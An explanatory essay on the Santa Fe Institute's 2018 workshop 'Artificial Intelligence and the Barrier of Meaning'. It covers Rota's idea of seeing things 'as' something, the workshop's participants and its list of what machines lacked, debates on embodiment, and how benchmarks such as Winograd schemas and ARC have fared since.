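# The Santa Fe Institute's 2018 Workshop "Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning"

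## What was the workshop, and who took part?

"Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning" was a three-day workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, in New Mexico, in October 2018. Thirty researchers from artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, psychology, animal behaviour, information theory, philosophy and other fields discussed what it takes to understand a situation, and whether machines could eventually do so. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell (Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute), Barbara Grosz (Harvard) and Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley) organised the workshop. Nearly all public information about it comes from Mitchell's seven-page report in *AI Magazine*, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020).

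The Santa Fe Institute is a private research centre that studies complex systems, such as ant colonies, economies and brains, whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. It picks a theme for each year, and the theme for 2018 was intelligence, natural and artificial. Each theme was planned the year before in small meetings of ten to fifteen people, where prepared talks were strongly discouraged. The questions for 2018 included whether a single general intelligence lies behind perception, movement and reasoning, and what new kinds of AI might come from studying the variety of animal minds. The October workshop fitted this theme. According to the institute's event page, it was closed to the public and was meant to bring AI scientists together with people who study how other complex systems extract meaning from information. The institute, the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* and the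 US National Science Foundation paid for it.

### Rota's phrase

The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from Gian-Carlo Rota (1932–1999), an Italian-born mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who specialized in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. He joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982, as Kung notes in the memoir *Gian-Carlo Rota* (2024). He also taught philosophy. In a foreword to Rota's *Indiscrete Thoughts* (1997), Reuben Hersh recalls that MIT's philosophers threatened to resign together if Rota's students got philosophy credit for the course. The president told them to go ahead, but they stayed and the students got credit.

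In 1986 the journal *Physica D* published Rota's three-page tribute to Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician and friend from the Los Alamos laboratory who had died two years earlier. In its 1997 reprint, *The barrier of meaning* begins with how much Ulam hated being alone, and how he would summon colleagues at odd hours to rescue him from some hotel room. The tribute also contains the sentence that Mitchell took up three decades later: "I wonder whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning."

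That sentence rests on an idea about perception that Rota and Ulam shared. We see a thing *as* something, rather than seeing a bare object and then working out what it is. We see a piece of metal as a key, a man in a car as a passenger, and some sheets of paper as a book. These examples are Ulam's. The blog essay *Like* (2025) takes them from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who took them from the physicist Heinz Pagels. Ulam told AI researchers, "It is the word 'as' that must be mathematically formalized", and said they would not get far until then. A piece of metal is a key because there are locks and people who want to get through doors, not because of anything in its shape.

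Readers of Rota's philosophy disagree a little about where he got this. Tragesser (1998), explaining Rota's "as" on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, traced it to Martin Heidegger. On this reading, almost nothing has a tidy identity of the form "X is B". There is X as A, X as B and X as C, just as one can speak of the mathematician Paul Erdős as a mathematician, as a nomad or as someone who worried about his digestion. Lobo (2023), in *Rota's variation on the eidetic identity*, traces it instead to Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear to us. Rota had struggled with Husserl's books for seven years until a passage suddenly made sense to him one morning in March 1964. Lobo still draws a point close to Tragesser's from Rota's lectures, which is that what a thing is depends on its context, and a full physical description of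 the thing will leave that out. Robert Sokolowski, in another foreword to *Indiscrete Thoughts*, gives the example of checkmate. It depends on certain pieces of wood standing on certain squares, but somebody who knew only about the wood would not know that the game was over.

If Rota was right, a machine could name every object in a photograph and still miss what a person sees there. Mitchell's report quotes Rota's sentence but does not discuss the theory of perception behind it. In the report, the barrier stands for the more general belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems do not yet understand, in a humanlike way, the concepts their makers try to teach them. Mitchell's own research is closer to Ulam's "as" than to this definition. As Hofstadter's doctoral student, she wrote Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles, and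 making an analogy means seeing one thing as another.

### AI in 2018

The participants were thinking mostly of deep neural networks. A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers, and a deep one has many layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. To train the network, people run examples through it and adjust the weights, which may number in the millions, to reduce its errors. In supervised learning, the examples come with correct answers supplied by people. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, for instance in a game, and receives a score.

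Researchers measured progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for scoring and comparing systems. The best known was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Another, SQuAD, had more than 100,000 questions about short passages of text. By 2018 neural networks were approaching human scores on some ImageNet tasks and had passed them on SQuAD. Programs could also transcribe speech, translate between many languages, and beat the best human players at chess and Go.

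They were also brittle. A small departure from the training examples could make them fail, often in ways no person would. Mitchell collected cases in a newspaper essay, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which the *New York Times* ran on 5 November 2018, within weeks of the workshop. The journal *Information* reprinted it in 2019. Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into French with *stylo*, the word for a writing pen. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a picture of a living room, vision programs began to mislabel the other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game better than any human failed when somebody moved the paddle on the screen. These examples don't show how translation or vision systems perform today, but the participants were looking at failures like these, which made the idea of a missing ingredient natural.

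Adversarial examples were more troubling. These are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine err, though a person wouldn't notice the change or wouldn't be misled by it. The attacker searches for the small change that pushes the network's output furthest in the wrong direction. Song and colleagues had put inconspicuous stickers on a stop sign, which made a vision system of the kind self-driving cars use read it as a different sign. Others had altered audio clips so that people heard background music while a voice assistant received a command.

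The essay and the workshop report differ on what it would take to get past the barrier. In the essay, which does not mention the workshop, Mitchell argued that it would probably require moving away from ever bigger networks and datasets. In the report, Mitchell wrote only that researchers were still debating whether more data or more layers would be enough, or whether something more fundamental was missing. Mitchell also took positions in the essay on forecasts and the dangers of AI, which the report does not discuss.

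The report does not use two terms that now dominate such discussions, large language model (LLM) and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs were at an early stage in 2018. Four years later the Santa Fe Institute said they had transformed AI, and gave this as its reason for a second workshop. AGI, or human-level AI, is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary a good deal, as do judgements about whether a given system qualifies.

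### The questions sent in advance

The organisers gave the participants five questions before the meeting. Slightly shortened, they were:

1. By what mechanisms do humans and other natural systems extract meaning from data or experience, and can AI researchers learn from them?
2. How much understanding do current AI systems need if they are to work reliably, especially in situations unlike their training?
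3. How far do systems need to understand in order to explain their decisions and predictions?
4. Does a lack of understanding make systems such as deep networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and is there a defence that does without humanlike understanding?
5. How do we determine whether a system actually understands?

The second and fourth questions are the most open. They allow for the possibility that an engineer could build a reliable translator or a secure vision system in some easier way, without making it understand anything. The first question is how people and animals extract meaning, which presupposes that they do. The fifth complicates all the others, because without some way to tell whether a system understands, nobody can say whether a lack of understanding caused a particular failure.

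### The participants

Mitchell's report lists thirty people with their institutions but does not sort them by discipline. The table below groups them by main line of work, though several would fit in two rows.

| Field | Participants |
|---|---|
| AI, machine learning and language processing | Dileep George, Barbara Grosz, Julia Hirschberg, Douwe Kiela, Percy Liang, Alan Mackworth, Melanie Mitchell, Tom Mitchell, Fernando Pereira, Bart Selman |
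| Robotics and biologically inspired computing | Joshua Bongard, Rodney Brooks, Melanie Moses |
| Psychology and cognitive science | Mirta Galesic, Alison Gopnik, Brenden Lake |
| Animal behaviour and animal societies | Jessica Flack, Irene Pepperberg |
| Neuroscience | Garrett Kenyon, Bruno Olshausen, Chris Wood |
| Philosophy | Christopher Mole, Michael Strevens |
| Mathematics, physics, statistics and complex systems | Jürgen Jost, David Krakauer, Cris Moore, Cosma Shalizi, David Wolpert |
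| Other | Gary Bengier (Bengier Foundation), Yarden Katz (biology and the critique of AI) |

Some participants had spent their careers on one of the five questions. Gopnik studies how small children learn about causes, for instance by working out which blocks make a toy machine light up. Pepperberg worked for thirty years with Alex, a grey parrot who could name the colour, shape and material of an object and tell what two objects had in common. Their results bear on the first question, because a toddler and a parrot both learn from far less data than a deep network. Lake had worked on the same gap through engineering. In 2015 he and two colleagues published a program that could recognise a new handwritten character, and draw new versions of it, after seeing a single example.

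Brooks is the best-known advocate of the view that intelligence needs a body. His robots of the 1980s and 1990s reacted directly to their surroundings, without first building a symbolic description of the world. *LLMs and the Human Condition* (2024) reports that people often dismissed them as "insect level intelligence", but that there is now wide agreement that intelligence is closely tied to having a body in the world. Bongard works on robots whose bodies and control systems evolve over many generations of trial and selection, and Moses works on swarms of simple robots modelled on foraging ants.

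Liang helped create the SQuAD benchmark, and a year after its release he and Robin Jia showed that adding a short, irrelevant snippet to the passage could fool programs that did well on such tests. George, a founder of the company Vicarious, co-wrote the work behind Mitchell's example of the moved paddle. He and his colleagues had responded to that failure with a system that learned cause and effect within a game, so that it could apply its knowledge to an altered version. Strevens, a philosopher of science, brought expertise relevant to the third question. He holds that explaining an event means identifying the causes that made a difference to it.

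Song is not among the thirty, although the report and the event page both list her as an organiser, with no reason given in either. The list also includes nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind, the two laboratories then most openly committed to building general AI; the people from industry came from Google, Facebook and two smaller companies. Mitchell writes in the report that all the participants agreed with the intuitions behind the claim that existing systems lack humanlike understanding and that this limits them. Given who attended, that agreement is unsurprising, and it would have meant more if the group had included a few convinced believers in large networks.

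The report mentions short talks and long discussions in small and large groups, but no programme or list of talk titles seems to be public. It attributes remarks to "one workshop participant" or, in one case, "a developmental psychologist at our meeting", and attaching names to them would be guesswork. The institute documented its later meetings on intelligence much better. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) covers a March 2021 workshop speaker by speaker, and the institute put the talks from the 2023 sequel on YouTube. For 2018 there is Mitchell's synthesis, which eight of the other participants, including Grosz, Liang, Pepperberg and Strevens, commented on or contributed to before publication.

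## What did the participants think machines lacked?

All the participants shared the intuition that existing AI lacked humanlike understanding, but they did not define it. Mitchell explains that "understanding" and "meaning" are what Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called suitcase words, because people pack many different things into them. In *CONSCIOUSNESS IS A BIG SUITCASE*, Minsky (1998) gave the example of a telephone. A person may represent one in a dozen ways, including as a dumbbell-shaped object, as something you talk into at one end and listen to at the other, and as a means of reaching somebody far away. If one way of thinking about it doesn't help, you switch to another. So there may be no single fact about whether somebody knows what a telephone is.

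The participants got around the problem by listing "correlates" of understanding, the abilities and features that accompany it in humans and other animals, and comparing these with the AI of the day. Minsky might have objected. *Part IV. CONSCIOUSNESS* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of the book from which Mitchell took the term, quotes the philosopher Aaron Sloman's complaint about people who look for correlates of consciousness as if it were one thing, like magnetism or temperature. Minsky agreed completely, and advised researchers to study the many separate abilities and try to design machines that have them. The chapter lists 27 different mental activities in one small episode, in which a woman crossing a street hears a car and decides to run. The workshop's list could be a first attempt at the same kind of breakdown, though Mitchell presents it only to give the flavour of a brainstorming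 session.

### The list

The first thing machines lacked was core knowledge, the expectations about the world that people and other animals seem to be born with or to acquire very early. They expect objects to behave in certain ways, and they take for granted that the world contains separate objects, events and causes. Humans also understand early on what communication is for and that other people have minds. Most AI systems of 2018 started with none of this. Mitchell doesn't specify whether core knowledge is innate or learned early. If babies learn it, a machine might learn it too, given the right experience, but if evolution supplied it, engineers may have to build it in.

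The second correlate is abstraction. Researchers usually tested a machine-learning system on the same sort of examples they had trained it on, so it only had to fill in the gaps between its training examples. People and most other animals can apply what they have learned to quite different situations by forming abstract representations and making analogies. Building on core knowledge, they can also learn a concept from a few examples and imagine things that have not happened.

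One participant suggested testing understanding with the word "jump". A machine that understood the word could jump when told to, point to somebody else who was jumping, and act out a jump with two fingers. It would also avoid hitting the ceiling and jump gently when people were close by, without being told to.

Obeying the command is the easiest part, since a programmer could connect the sound of the word to a motor. To recognise someone else's jump, the machine has to connect its own movement with how such a movement looks from outside. It has to see the fingers *as* legs, which is the kind of seeing Ulam had in mind. It also needs some knowledge of objects to avoid the ceiling, and of people to be careful near bystanders. The test works best if nobody has prepared for it, because an engineer who knew it in advance could train a separate program for each part, and the machine would pass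 without any general concept of jumping. The test also assumes a body, so a program that handled only text would fail the first command whatever concepts it had.

Several participants complained that perception in neural networks was passive. In the networks they had in mind, a picture passes through the layers only once. An animal looks again, or moves its head, and what it has already found guides where it looks next. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a later Santa Fe workshop, describes a talk by the psychologist Linda Smith on how infants shape their own data by moving around, handling objects and following their parents' gaze. Some people at the talk thought a network could learn the same things from recordings of what infants see and hear. Smith agreed that this might work, but thought the resulting system might lack an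 infant's general ability to learn. Others were more pessimistic and argued that a learner has to interfere with things to find out what causes what.

The fourth correlate also centers on causes. According to the participants, understanding a situation means having a model of the things in it and how they affect one another, and using that model to predict and act. A network that labels photographs or picks moves in a game does not obviously need such a model.

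The fifth, metacognition, is the ability to model one's own thinking. It lets people explain their decisions, notice when they are missing information, and work out where to get it. Mitchell does not explicitly contrast people with machines here, and Minsky's interview gives a reason to be careful about doing so. Minsky thought that people had very poor access to the workings of their own minds, and that some computer programs already kept better records of what they had been doing, though they could not make good use of those records.

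Mitchell cites no studies for these five items. The citations begin with embodiment, the idea that understanding comes from a brain and a body acting together in the world. If that is right, an isolated brain, which most AI resembles, could not achieve understanding. A body can save a brain some work. Nick Cheney, who designs virtual robots, pointed out at the 2022 workshop that a soft hand moulds itself to whatever it grips, while a rigid hand needs a program to work out where the fingers should go.

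But a body is not enough. Self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners also sense their surroundings and act on them, and Mitchell notes that they have not achieved humanlike understanding. The last correlate is therefore evolutionary history. Humans, and to some extent other animals, have inherited a common brain structure for turning signals from the world into an internal representation. As an example, Mitchell cites evidence that people and animals have evolved circuits for an intuitive sense of quantity, which may be why children grasp the number line so easily.

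### Is machine learning learning the wrong way?

The participants also discussed whether AI researchers had misunderstood what learning is. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that examples are "independently and identically distributed", or IID. Suppose researchers shuffle 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs, train a program on 8,000 of them to tell the animals apart, and test it on the other 2,000. The photographs are independent if nobody chose one because of another, and identically distributed if they all come from the same source, with the same mix of breeds, cameras and lighting. Ten frames from a video of one cat would not be independent, and test photographs from a night-vision camera would not have the same distribution as the training photographs.

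When both conditions hold, the test gives a good estimate of future performance. If the program gets 5 percent of the 2,000 photographs wrong, its error rate on further photographs from the same source is very probably between 4 and 6 percent. The test doesn't give a reliable estimate for photographs from the night-vision camera.

People do not learn from IID data. They move between very different tasks, and their expectations affect what they notice. Some participants argued that people even prefer examples that are not IID. A developmental psychologist at the meeting said that mothers, without realising it, give their babies a non-random sample of speech. Mothers push sounds to extremes and use many that are close to the boundary between one speech sound and another. Babies seem to pay more attention to these edge cases than to normal speech, and generalise from them easily.

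This is a good example, although Mitchell does not cite the studies behind it. It is also a criticism of how people train neural networks, not of the networks themselves. An engineer could pick unusual and instructive examples, as a mother does, but would lose the simple guarantee that comes with IID data.

A second doubt was about the cost function, the measure of a network's error that training tries to reduce. Mitchell writes that it is unclear what one would have to optimise to get the correlates of understanding, and that optimisation may be the wrong framework. At the 2022 workshop the linguist Chris Potts compared a chess program that learns only to continue recorded games with one that also gets the possible moves, practice games and a reward for winning. Potts thought the first could learn a great deal. But its cost function rewards likely moves, even when they are bad. It is not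 obvious what the equivalent of winning would be for a child. Smith said at the same meeting that theories with a single motive for learning, such as curiosity, had turned out too simple. Children also keep going back to familiar objects, which seems to help them remember.

The participants also talked about the "short and narrow life" of machine-learning systems. Researchers typically built a system for one set of experiments, trained it on a restricted dataset and abandoned it once the paper was done. The system was never under pressure to develop abstract ideas it could use elsewhere. Mitchell suggests that humanlike abstractions may require something like an infant's development, and recalls Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already funding work on a program with the common sense of an 18-month-old.

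Gopnik later argued more fully for long childhoods. According to Millhouse and colleagues' report on the 2021 workshop, she sees childhood as a time to explore, before people have to use what they know as adults. In several species, longer immaturity goes with higher adult intelligence. But the complaint about narrow training is now outdated. By 2022, Liang was describing foundation models, such as LLMs, which are trained broadly from the start.

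### Does understanding need a body?

Mitchell calls embodiment controversial but writes that evidence from several fields supports an essential role for the body in virtually all aspects of thinking. Neuroscientists have found extensive connections between the brain areas that control movement and those involved in thought. According to a 2016 review, babies begin to understand other people's goals only once they can reach for things themselves. A 1999 psychology paper argued that people understand even abstract concepts by mentally simulating physical actions. Mitchell also points to metaphors, such as greeting somebody warmly or giving them the cold shoulder, and cites a 1980 book and an experimental study of warmth.

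The study has not held up. *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (Williams and Bargh, 2008) reported two experiments. In the first, 41 people briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee and then judged a stranger's personality. Those with the hot cup judged the stranger to be more generous and caring. In the second, about fifty people handled a hot or cold therapeutic pack and then chose a reward for themselves or a friend. Seventy-five percent of those with the cold pack chose the reward for themselves, compared with 46 percent of those with the hot pack.

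In *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth"* (2014), Lynott and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 861 people at three sites, without letting the researchers know who had which pack. They found no effect at any site, and at one of them, Kenyon College in Ohio, the people with the hot pack were the more selfish. In *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (2018), Chabris and colleagues repeated both experiments with more than three times as many people as the originals. They found correlations of about zero, compared with about 0.3 in the originals. In *Physical and social warmth* (2024), Koppang, Harem and colleagues gave hot tea or iced water to 127 students in California and Norway. They found no overall effect, though their study was small enough to miss a weak one.

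Lynott's result was six years old when Mitchell's report came out, and Mitchell should have mentioned it. Losing the coffee experiment as evidence does not refute embodiment. People call each other warm and cold, and the experiment had seemed to show that this metaphor affects how they think as well as how they talk. Koppang and colleagues mention a diary study in which 235 people rated themselves as more agreeable on days when they felt physically warmer, but a diary can't show which feeling caused the other. At the 2022 workshop, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto cited a better kind of evidence, from experiments in which disrupting the brain's motor areas made it harder for people to understand related words.

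Even that would only show how people understand things, and a machine might do it differently. At the 2022 workshop, nearly everyone accepted that the body matters greatly during a child's development. They disagreed about whether it still matters to adult thinking, and about what this means for AI. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa brought up patients temporarily paralysed by drugs, who can hardly interact with the world but stay conscious and think more or less normally. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome, who have written books by blinking.

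These patients had working bodies while growing up, so their cases do not settle whether a mind could develop without one. Another philosopher, Lisa Miracchi, objected that such exceptional cases don't show that the outside world is irrelevant to what a thought means. To illustrate her position, suppose that one species of frog eats flies and another eats ants, and that both have the same circuit for detecting a small moving speck. The circuit's signal means "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other, and nothing inside the frog's head accounts for the difference. If human thoughts are like that, the meaning of a machine's internal states would depend partly on its interactions with the world.

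Liang was more optimistic about machines without bodies. According to Millhouse and colleagues, Liang said that blind children often learn to use colour words surprisingly well because language is full of clues about which things have which colours. Liang also described models that learned to predict the steps of an everyday task, such as making a peanut butter sandwich, from a series of pictures. Labelling the actions mostly sped up the training and did little to improve the result. Blind children also touch and handle things, so their example supports learning colour words from language more strongly than it supports learning from language alone. Even the optimists at the meeting conceded that progress might require sounds, images and other data besides text.

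### Is thinking information processing?

Most AI researchers and many cognitive scientists treat thinking as computation, in which a brain takes in perceptions, performs operations on them and produces actions. The argument about bodies led some of the 2018 participants to wonder whether this was enough to explain understanding. They pointed out that scientists have a great deal of data on the brains of jumping spiders and of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, but still cannot explain how those brains produce the animals' behaviour. Participants suggested other frameworks, including control theory (the mathematics of feedback) and dynamical systems theory (which describes how a system changes over time). Mitchell adds that an entirely new framework may be necessary.

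The worm is weak evidence for that. Biologists may lack the right measurements or not yet have worked out what the worm's brain computes. Engineers also routinely run models from control theory and dynamical systems on ordinary computers, so a program might still be able to imitate a brain that works in one of those ways.

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle had made a more radical objection, that running a program is never enough by itself to make a system's states be about anything. He held that a machine that really thought would need causal powers equal to those of a brain. If Searle is right, no amount of data on worms or people would show programmers how to get past the barrier of meaning. Aizawa takes nearly the opposite view, that thinking *is* a kind of computation, and suspects that many AI systems are just running the wrong algorithms. The 2018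 participants who doubted the computational picture were asking whether it explains enough, which did not require them to go as far as Searle.

### What the list can show

A list of things that accompany understanding does not show whether each one is essential to it, useful, or just part of being an animal. Gopnik argued in 2021 that grandparents play a special part in human learning by passing on what they know to children. A machine may well need some way to receive knowledge from others, but books could partly provide this in place of grandparents.

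In a talk at the same 2021 workshop, Mitchell said it would be hasty to dismiss curiosity, or the habit of watching where other people look, as quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need something similar. That is fair, but it would be just as hasty to assume that they are requirements. The way to find out is to see what a mind that lacks one of these features can still do. Paralysed patients and blind children are imperfect examples of such minds, and they can still do a great deal.

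Mitchell suggests in her report that the structure of the brain may matter less than the evolutionary process that produced it. Robots that evolved through repeated contact with their surroundings might therefore come to understand them, "even if that understanding is encoded in structures very different than the human brain." If so, the lack of a humanlike brain is not in itself a reason to think that a machine cannot understand. The participants Bongard and Moses co-wrote the works that Mitchell cites on this approach.

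One participant doubted that understanding is a single thing and argued that anyone who thinks it is should have to show it in data on human thinking and the brain. In 2021, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, had a related disagreement over what counts as intelligence. Dennett pointed out that even insect larvae can do things competently without comprehending why, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for the ability to "know what to do when you don't know what to do." Krakauer was more willing to call skill in one narrow area intelligent, which lets biologists judge each species by the problems it faces.

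If the doubter is right, the phrase "barrier of meaning" is misleading, because there is no single barrier. Machines could acquire some of the abilities on the list long before others, and perhaps never need a few of them. Minsky had made a similar point in 1980, in the same journal issue as Searle's article, writing that words like "believe", "know" and "mean" were "technically too coarse to support powerful theories." Mitchell quotes this with some sympathy, but replies that scientists often work with ill-defined concepts, such as "gene" in biology and "force" in physics. The comparison is a little generous, because geneticists could count tall and short pea plants long before they knew what a gene was made of, while the participants had no agreed way to measure understanding.

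## How can one test for understanding, and what have tests shown since 2018?

The last of the organisers' five questions was how to determine whether a system understands. Most AI researchers in 2018 would have looked at its benchmark scores, but several participants thought these were a poor guide. Networks scored close to humans on ImageNet, but Mitchell writes that they were still far worse than people at recognising objects in general. Many papers reported a slightly higher ImageNet score without showing what the network was recognising or how easily it might fail. Researchers with an original idea that did not beat the record often had trouble publishing it at the top conferences.

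SQuAD had the same problem. Programs had quickly passed the human score on it, but answering questions in general remained very hard for them. One participant blamed "cheap tricks", which researchers usually call shortcuts. A shortcut is a statistical regularity in a test that lets a program answer correctly without the ability the test was meant to measure.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe an example from another benchmark. Each item gave an argument and two statements, and the program had to pick the statement consistent with the argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since somebody who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. The language model BERT did nearly as well as people. Then researchers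 noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the items to remove this clue, BERT did no better than guessing.

Jia and Liang found a similar weakness in programs that did well on SQuAD. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One passage mentioned that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. A program answered correctly until they added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and then it answered "Jeff Dean". The average score of sixteen published programs fell from 75 to 36 percent. When Jia and Liang also allowed ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four programs fell to 7 percent. The right answer had not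 changed, so the programs must have been relying heavily on matching words.

### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to rule out shortcuts. It uses Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences modelled on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The best known begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" must be the trophy, because an object can be too large for its container. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Because only that word changes, a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun will be right for one version and wrong for the other. The rules also excluded sentences that word associations would give away. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

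In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report that no program at a 2016 competition did much better than chance, which is 50 percent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1 percent, to 2018. Kocijan and colleagues also report that by November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1 percent on a collection of Winograd schemas, and that people in one study scored 92 percent on part of that collection.

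In 2011 Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, concluded that he was right, and that solving the schemas does not demonstrate common sense, let alone intelligence. The designers had decided not to ask programs to explain their answers because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Other researchers later asked programs to identify the correct explanation for an answer, and the programs seemed unable to do so.

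A replacement called WinoGrande had about 44,000 sentences, filtered to remove word associations that gave away the answer, but a program soon beat this test too, scoring 91 percent. Some of its items were carelessly written. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because something was square, and the program had to identify what was square, though the sentence already gave the answer.

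One workshop participant said that any fixed challenge probably allows shortcuts, and this history supports that, though some programs with high scores may not have used them. Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common sense, but they were writing in January 2022, before ChatGPT. The workshop report's claim that answering questions in general is still very hard for machines is now out of date. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that LLMs quickly mastered the harder successors to SQuAD too, and that a single model can now handle a vast range of language tasks.

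### Better tests

Some participants proposed that each project use many small, independently created benchmarks, so that a program could not succeed by exploiting the quirks of one. Others wanted researchers to keep creating new benchmarks and to run already published systems on them. Still others thought the field should consider how to do research without benchmark competitions.

Researchers have kept creating new benchmarks since 2018, partly because models kept getting close to full marks on the old ones. The competitions continue, and companies routinely announce a new model along with its benchmark scores.

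But new questions don't show why a model gets them right. Changing a question slightly, as Jia and Liang did, often helps. Keller and Eisenmann give an example based on a children's test in which somebody finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A child who understands other people's beliefs will say that this person expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed tests like this one, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it failed to recognise that the person would know there was popcorn inside.

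That looked like a shortcut. Other researchers then found that many such errors went away when they explained that transparency let the person see the popcorn. So the model may have been able to keep track of beliefs but bad at working out what people can see. Failing a test can therefore be as misleading as passing one. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old.

### Puzzles about abstraction

Mitchell's group has concentrated on abstraction, one of the abilities the participants thought machines lacked. Its tests build on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only core knowledge, such as what an object is. ConceptARC, a simpler collection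 that Mitchell helped create, covers 16 concepts, including "inside and outside" and "same and different".

Scores on ARC have risen quickly. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 had no robust, humanlike ability to abstract. About a year later, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on ARC, and 88 percent with more computing power. People average 64 percent on a somewhat easier set. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) acknowledges that by September 2026 models scored close to the maximum. Two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3, are meant to be harder.

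To test whether models find the rules that people find, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked for the rule as well as the answer in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave o3 and two other models the 480 test grids of ConceptARC as tables of numbers that stood for colours. o3 got 76 percent right, and people, who saw pictures, got 73 percent. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 percent for people.

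In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. People might also find odd patterns if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this. The researchers also could not classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. When the models saw pictures, the scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 solved 29 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 percent, so it often found the rule but failed to draw the right grid.

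In the 2026 study, Beger and colleagues tested whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge which examples followed it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 percent of them. On fifty newly written puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 percent.

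Those last figures may make the models look worse than they are, because anyone would find five tests harder than one, and the researchers did not measure how people would do. Most people could not write the program. The models mostly ran at low effort, and each test took place in a fresh conversation, so a model could not refer back to a rule it had already worked out. Still, the models were inconsistent even on rules they seemed to have mastered. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 ten times, using new examples, on each of twenty puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once on fifteen of the puzzles.

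In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of eight language models solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It was weakest at counting, ordering, and judging whether things were the same. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, and the best commercial models might do better.

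The same researchers also trained a tiny network on only these puzzles. Given 24 examples of each rule instead of three, it solved all ten grids for 58 percent of the rules, far more than any of the language models did. Few people would say that this network understands anything, so consistency on a test does not prove understanding either.

The 2018 complaint that networks struggle to abstract is therefore still partly true. Models can now find many of the rules that GPT-4 could not, but they do not always find the rules people would, and they do not apply rules reliably.

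### Easy questions and hard theorems

Models are also still brittle, though less so than before. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

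Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model with a 97 percent chance of getting each question right will get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time if its mistakes are random. The researchers also started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general. But an error rate of even 2 percent matters to somebody who wants to hand over thousands of simple decisions to a model.

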